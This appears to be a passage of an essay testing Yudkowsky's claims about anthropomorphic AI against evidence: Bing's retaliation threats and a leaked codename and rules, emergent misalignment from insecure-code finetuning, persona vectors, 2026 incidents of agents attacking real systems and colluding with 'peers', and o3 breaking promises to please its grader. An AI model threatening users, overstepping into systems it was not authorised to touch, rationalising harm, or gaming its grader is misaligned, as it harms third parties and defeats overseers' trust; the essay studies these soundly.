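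This exposes a gap in the argument from complex adaptations. Nothing in the code that trains a language model resembles a retaliation instinct, but the training data contains many examples of people retaliating, and the network can learn the pattern from them without repeating the evolution that produced the instinct. The argument doesn't establish whether the network will learn only to describe retaliation or will also learn to retaliate.

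### Punching back from memory

Yudkowsky came close to seeing this himself. In footnote 16 of the 2001 text, he calls it "a genuine possibility" that a fairly stupid AI would quickly retrieve the answer "punch back" from its memories of human literature. He adds that such an AI would have little sense of context and might instead try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it any more.

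In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of users a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. Futurism's *Out for Blood* reports that when the journalist Avram Piltch asked the chatbot about its critics, it said it could sue them, or "harm them back in retaliation, but only if they harm me first" or asked it for harmful content. It added that it preferred not to harm anyone unless necessary. According to Tom's Hardware, when Piltch asked how it would harm people, it described no plan and directed him to suicide prevention resources. It did name two people it said had harmed it, both of whom had exposed its weaknesses. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* describes how one of them, a student named Marvin von Hagen, had got it to reveal its confidential codename, Sydney, and what looked like its list of rules.

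The same chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it was in love with him because he was the first person to listen to it. Fortune (2023) reports that it then asked whether he believed, trusted and liked it.

So Bing produced both the retaliation and the lovesickness described in Yudkowsky's footnote. Its promise not to harm people unless they harmed it first is close to Tit for Tat, the strategy that he thought an AI would need "tremendous genius" to reinvent. Bing didn't need to reinvent it, because it could draw on a great deal of writing by people who already think that way. The footnote was also partly right about stupidity, because Bing knew far more facts than any of its users but was bad at judging which human reaction suited a conversation with a search engine.

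The outbursts are good evidence that a machine can reproduce human patterns nobody intended it to have, but much weaker evidence that Bing wanted revenge or love. Piltch had asked Bing about its enemies, and Roose had asked about its "shadow self", a term for the hidden, darker part of a person's mind. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* quotes Microsoft as blaming long sessions of 15 or more questions and the model's tendency to reflect the tone people used with it. On this explanation, Bing was continuing a dramatic scene that its users had helped to start.

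Treating Bing as a person would have helped someone predict its next sentence but misled them about how it would behave the next day. A person who declares love or threatens revenge usually remembers it. Bing began each new chat with no memory of the last one, so any feelings it had for Roose ended with the conversation.

### Villains' speeches

In a bolder passage of the 2001 text, Yudkowsky guarantees that an AI bent on exterminating humanity would make no self-justifying speeches. The film clichés he lists next include an evil AI that feels the need to justify itself to humans and a good AI that turns evil and instantly acquires all the negative human emotions.

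A 2025 experiment produced something close to both. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for ordinary code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave practically none. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, it gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

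The retrained model sometimes answered that AIs are superior and should enslave humans when asked for its philosophical thoughts about humans and AIs. It sometimes chose leading Nazis when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner. It also gave dangerous advice to users who only said they were bored. Models trained on secure code didn't behave like this, and models trained on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested for a computer security class didn't either.

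The last result rules out the explanation that insecure code simply damages the model. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by asking what sort of character would write each reply. Someone who secretly puts flaws into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, while someone who writes flawed code for a teacher is just being helpful. Training on secretly flawed code therefore makes a malicious Assistant more probable.

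One can put this in terms of probability, treating each training example as evidence about the character. Suppose the network starts with a 1% chance that the Assistant is malicious, and a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as a helpful one to insert an unrequested flaw. Each example then multiplies the odds of malice by ten:

| Examples seen | Probability that the Assistant is malicious |
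|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 91% |

If the user asks for the flaw, both kinds of assistant will supply it, so the multiplier is about one and the probability stays near 1%. Real training is much messier. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to describe training as purely updating on evidence, and the retrained GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers most of the time.

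Marks and colleagues describe a study in which Wang and others found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they called the "toxic persona". Misaligned behaviour became more common when they strengthened the pattern and rarer when they weakened it. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. This suggests that the extra training drew on a type of villain the model had already learned about. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is broad but varies from question to question. The network's activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would bring out the misalignment. This also points to something already present in the model.

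Strictly speaking, none of this refutes Yudkowsky's guarantee, which covers only an AI that is trying to exterminate humanity. The retrained GPT-4o was answering questions. An AI that had such a plan would have good reason to keep quiet about it, as he pointed out elsewhere in the 2001 text. But "guaranteed" was too strong, because he based it on the claim that only AIs in Hollywood films make such speeches, and developers now train AI on writing that includes Hollywood's ideas about AI.

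The writing that warns about AI is in the training data too. Marks and colleagues report an experiment in which someone began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". They think it extremely implausible that Claude's later training had rewarded this goal. It is much more likely that the goal came from stories about dangerous AI, in which Bostrom's paperclip maker is a stock figure. They also cite Tice and others, who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to a model's pre-training data made the resulting assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

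### The case for treating the assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues conclude that anthropomorphic reasoning about AI assistants is often productive, nearly the reverse of what Yudkowsky told his readers in 2001. Their claim is about the Assistant, which is like a character in a story, and not about the network, which is like the story's author. It may well be a mistake to credit the network with beliefs and desires. But readers can discuss what Hamlet wants without thinking that ink and paper want anything, and knowing what he wants helps them guess what he will do next.

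Much of the evidence concerns humanlike behaviour that serves no obvious purpose. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the same work, mentions that Claude once promised to deliver snacks to the company's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Marks and colleagues add that Claude writes about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. It is hard to see why a developer would train for this, but a network that had learned how people behave under pressure might do it anyway.

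Researchers have also found some of these traits inside the networks. In 2025 Anthropic identified what it calls persona vectors, patterns of activity that control a model's character traits, including "evil", flattering users and making things up. Marks and colleagues report that strengthening a pattern brings out the trait, and that prompts and further training can both shift the same patterns. In another study, researchers found an "Assistant axis" in the network's activity, with the assistant at one end, close to helpful, professional human types. The axis existed before developers trained the model to be an assistant, when it seemed to represent human characters of that kind.

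Describing a model in human terms is useful if it leads to better decisions. Suppose a developer wants Claude to keep some of its instructions confidential. The developer could train Claude to tell users that it has no such instructions, or that it can't discuss them. Both replies protect the secret, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the lie will make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things, so they recommend the second reply. Someone who thought of the model as a simple machine would have no reason to expect the two replies to affect its other behavior differently.

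Marks and colleagues make a similar prediction about resentment. If the Assistant's character includes a belief that humans have mistreated it, for instance by forcing it to do menial work without its consent, the network may portray the Assistant as resentful, and the Assistant could then sabotage its developer. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a very similar prediction about unpaid work as anthropomorphic, but they object to assuming humanlike emotions "without further argument", and Marks and colleagues supply an argument. It requires only that people in the training data often resent such treatment and that the network carries the pattern over to the character it plays, not that the machine feels anything. Marks and colleagues present such sabotage as a possibility and cite no case in which an assistant took revenge for being overworked.

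The account is weak in how it explains failures. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the equation in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Few people would do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a consistent character and failed, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. This may be right, but if humanlike behaviour supports the theory and inhuman behaviour only shows that the network plays its part badly, it is hard to say what would count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of mechanomorphism has the same problem.

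Marks and colleagues also do not claim that the character explains everything, and they describe a range of views on what lies behind it. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that could drop the character to pursue its own goals. Researchers like to draw this agent as a tentacled monster holding a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In between, the network might have learned a simple way of choosing among characters, such as picking whichever keeps the user talking. The system would then have a goal that none of its characters had.

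One of their experiments shows why it is hard to choose between these views. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). The model had to continue the user's message, so it was not writing as the Assistant, but it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The pre-trained network it came from showed no such preference. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected the model's predictions of what the user would write.

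### What a humanlike surface leaves open

Yudkowsky and Soares published their supplement on anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism in 2025, after chatbots had been imitating people convincingly for several years. They still expect superhuman AI to be indifferent to people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that one can't assume an AI works like a human or like a stereotypical machine, and has to look at how people make it and how it behaves.

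They also reject the scenario in which an AI pursues its task until humanity is dead without knowing that anyone would object. Like Yudkowsky's maker of smiley faces, such an AI would know that people objected but might not care. By this reasoning, the more a language model learns about people, the better it will understand their wishes, but that alone gives it no reason to act on them.

Their example of misleadingly humanlike behavior comes from chess. In the first game of his 1996 match against Deep Blue, Kasparov saw the computer sacrifice a pawn and thought it "a wonderful and extremely human move". Deep Blue had found the move by searching an enormous number of positions. It had no sense of beauty, no wish to prove itself and no enjoyment of the game. So an observer could not tell how the machine had produced the move from how human it seemed.

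Deep Blue is an imperfect comparison for language models. It made moves similar to those of human players because those moves win games, not because its programmers were trying to make it play like a person. Pre-training, however, penalises a language model for every difference between its predictions and what a person wrote, so the model is more likely to develop something like human ways of thinking. Still, predicting a person doesn't require being like one. A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone, and a model that predicts both murderers and saints can hardly share all their goals.

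The two sides therefore disagree more about what will happen as training changes than about chatbots. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to have familiar causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to lead, in complex ways, to strange actions that nobody asked for. Who is right depends partly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. Unlike imitation, which ties a model to human examples, this method rewards anything that works. Marks and colleagues accept that greatly expanding this later training could produce goals that belong to no persona. But they had not noticed their account's predictions getting worse during 2025, when developers substantially expanded reinforcement learning.

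### Motives in the incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, caused real damage, so investigators could look for motives in what models did as well as in what they said. In September Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because someone had configured the tests wrongly.

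Anthropic found two problems, which it called recklessness and biased reasoning. The models kept pursuing their assigned exercise even when this could do harm, and they tended to dismiss evidence that they were dealing with real systems. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done and no sign of any goal beyond the task.

The recklessness fits Yudkowsky's picture of indifference fairly well. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When researchers later re-ran it from various points in the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its indifference was therefore only partial, since it behaved as if other people's interests counted for something, though not enough to make it stop when harm was uncertain. Claude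 Opus 4.7, another of the models, attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The biased reasoning looks more human. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise it as real. The copy in the middle of the task had reached the conclusion that allowed it to continue, much as people do when they want something to be permissible. In 2001 Yudkowsky attributed such self-serving beliefs to human tribal politics, and thought that an AI would be as likely to bias its beliefs in favour of a tadpole as in favour of itself. Mythos 5 instead biased its beliefs in favour of its task.

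An AI with no concern about harm would hardly need to believe that its targets were simulated. Training may have pushed the model both to finish tasks and to avoid hurting people, and this belief may have let it appear to do both. It may also have learned to rationalise from human writing. Anthropic looked for the cause in the model's training and couldn't find a single one, so the bias doesn't clearly support either explanation.

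An investigation of OpenAI's agents gives a more detailed list of motives. In July, about 700 agents that were supposed to be working separately took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined why. Two of them work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research. They used AI tools to label the reasons that appeared in the written reasoning of 100 agents which had joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

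| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the program that would score their work | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' work | 89 |
| Gaining shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Another 25 were following an assignment from other agents, and 25 were trying to reset the system they were working on. These numbers are approximate because the investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail, but none of the reasons was hostility to Hugging Face or to people in general. Most of the agents seem to have treated the company as a place that might hold useful information, as Yudkowsky would have expected of machines that neither hate nor love anyone.

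Other details fit this less well. The agents often gave up time, and sometimes their own chance of success, to help what they called their "peers". In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected AIs to form alliances when doing so benefited them, but he thought any further loyalty would need special support from programmers or evolution. The agents' loyalty may have come from human writing, which is full of it, or from their training, which one researcher told the investigators had included some cooperation with other agents. Many agents also noted that the attack was outside their task or raised ethical doubts, though this rarely changed what they did. One made an excuse that many people have made, reasoning that the target was out of scope, but "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

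The agents' preoccupation with their scores raises the further possibility that a model is trying to earn a high score for its own sake. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores what the model does. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers' wishes will behave identically to one that does whatever is rewarded. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each then faced a task it could complete only by breaking a promise.

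They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was honest mainly when it expected the grader to reward honesty. Its attention to the grader also extended to trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The trend was upward across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied.

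This fits neither account neatly. An AI that follows a grader against its developers' wishes is indifferent to those wishes, but its goal is a judge's approval rather than something arbitrary, such as the paperclips in the usual story. Its resemblance to students who study for the exam and not for the subject is weak evidence that the behaviour is human, because almost any behaviour resembles something people do, and the tendency grew during reinforcement learning, after the model had already learned from human text. The closest thing in the 2001 text is the discussion of wireheading, in which a sign of success replaces success itself. Højmark and colleagues' method can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

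### Whether the public makes the mistake

This evidence concerns AI systems, but Yudkowsky's diagnosis is also a claim about people. Millions of people now talk to chatbots, so psychologists can test that claim without relying on stories about God or an imaginary computer.

In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Colombatto and Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT. Two-thirds thought it was at least possible that ChatGPT had some degree of conscious experience, and people who used it more tended to rate it as more conscious. This correlation counts slightly against the theory that people see humans in machines because they lack better knowledge. But people can use a chatbot often without knowing how it works, and those who already think of it as a companion may use it more.

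The survey shows that people readily attribute minds to AI, but not that they are mistaken. There is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, so their answers cannot be checked. Attributions of morality raise a similar difficulty. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni et al., 2024) asked 299 American adults to rate short explanations of why certain acts were right or wrong. Without knowing who had written the explanations, participants generally rated GPT-4's above those by humans, including for how virtuous and trustworthy the author seemed. They were judging the text, and GPT-4's may have been better. It would be a mistake, however, to conclude that GPT-4 will also act virtuously.

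*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing beliefs about motives. The researchers told each of 310 people that a chatbot for mental health support had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, and then let them talk to it. What people heard didn't change the chatbot. Afterwards, 88% of those told it was caring agreed that it was, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative agreed that it was manipulative. This difference supports Yudkowsky's later worry that people will too easily believe an AI is on their side.

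Of the people told that the chatbot had no motives, 79% described it as neutral. One might expect a single sentence to have much less effect if the bias were as insidious as Yudkowsky claimed, but these people were answering a direct question. Barrett and Keil's students also answered direct questions about God correctly before making errors on the story task. None of these experiments on AI used a story task, so they can't show whether people who say that a chatbot has no motives still interpret its behaviour as if it had some.

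Misplaced trust may also have less to do with attributing humanlike feelings to AI than Yudkowsky feared. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming had 410 people rate the mental capacities of a language model and then decide whether to change their answers based on its advice. People who thought the model more intelligent followed its advice more, while those who credited it with more feelings and experiences followed it somewhat less.
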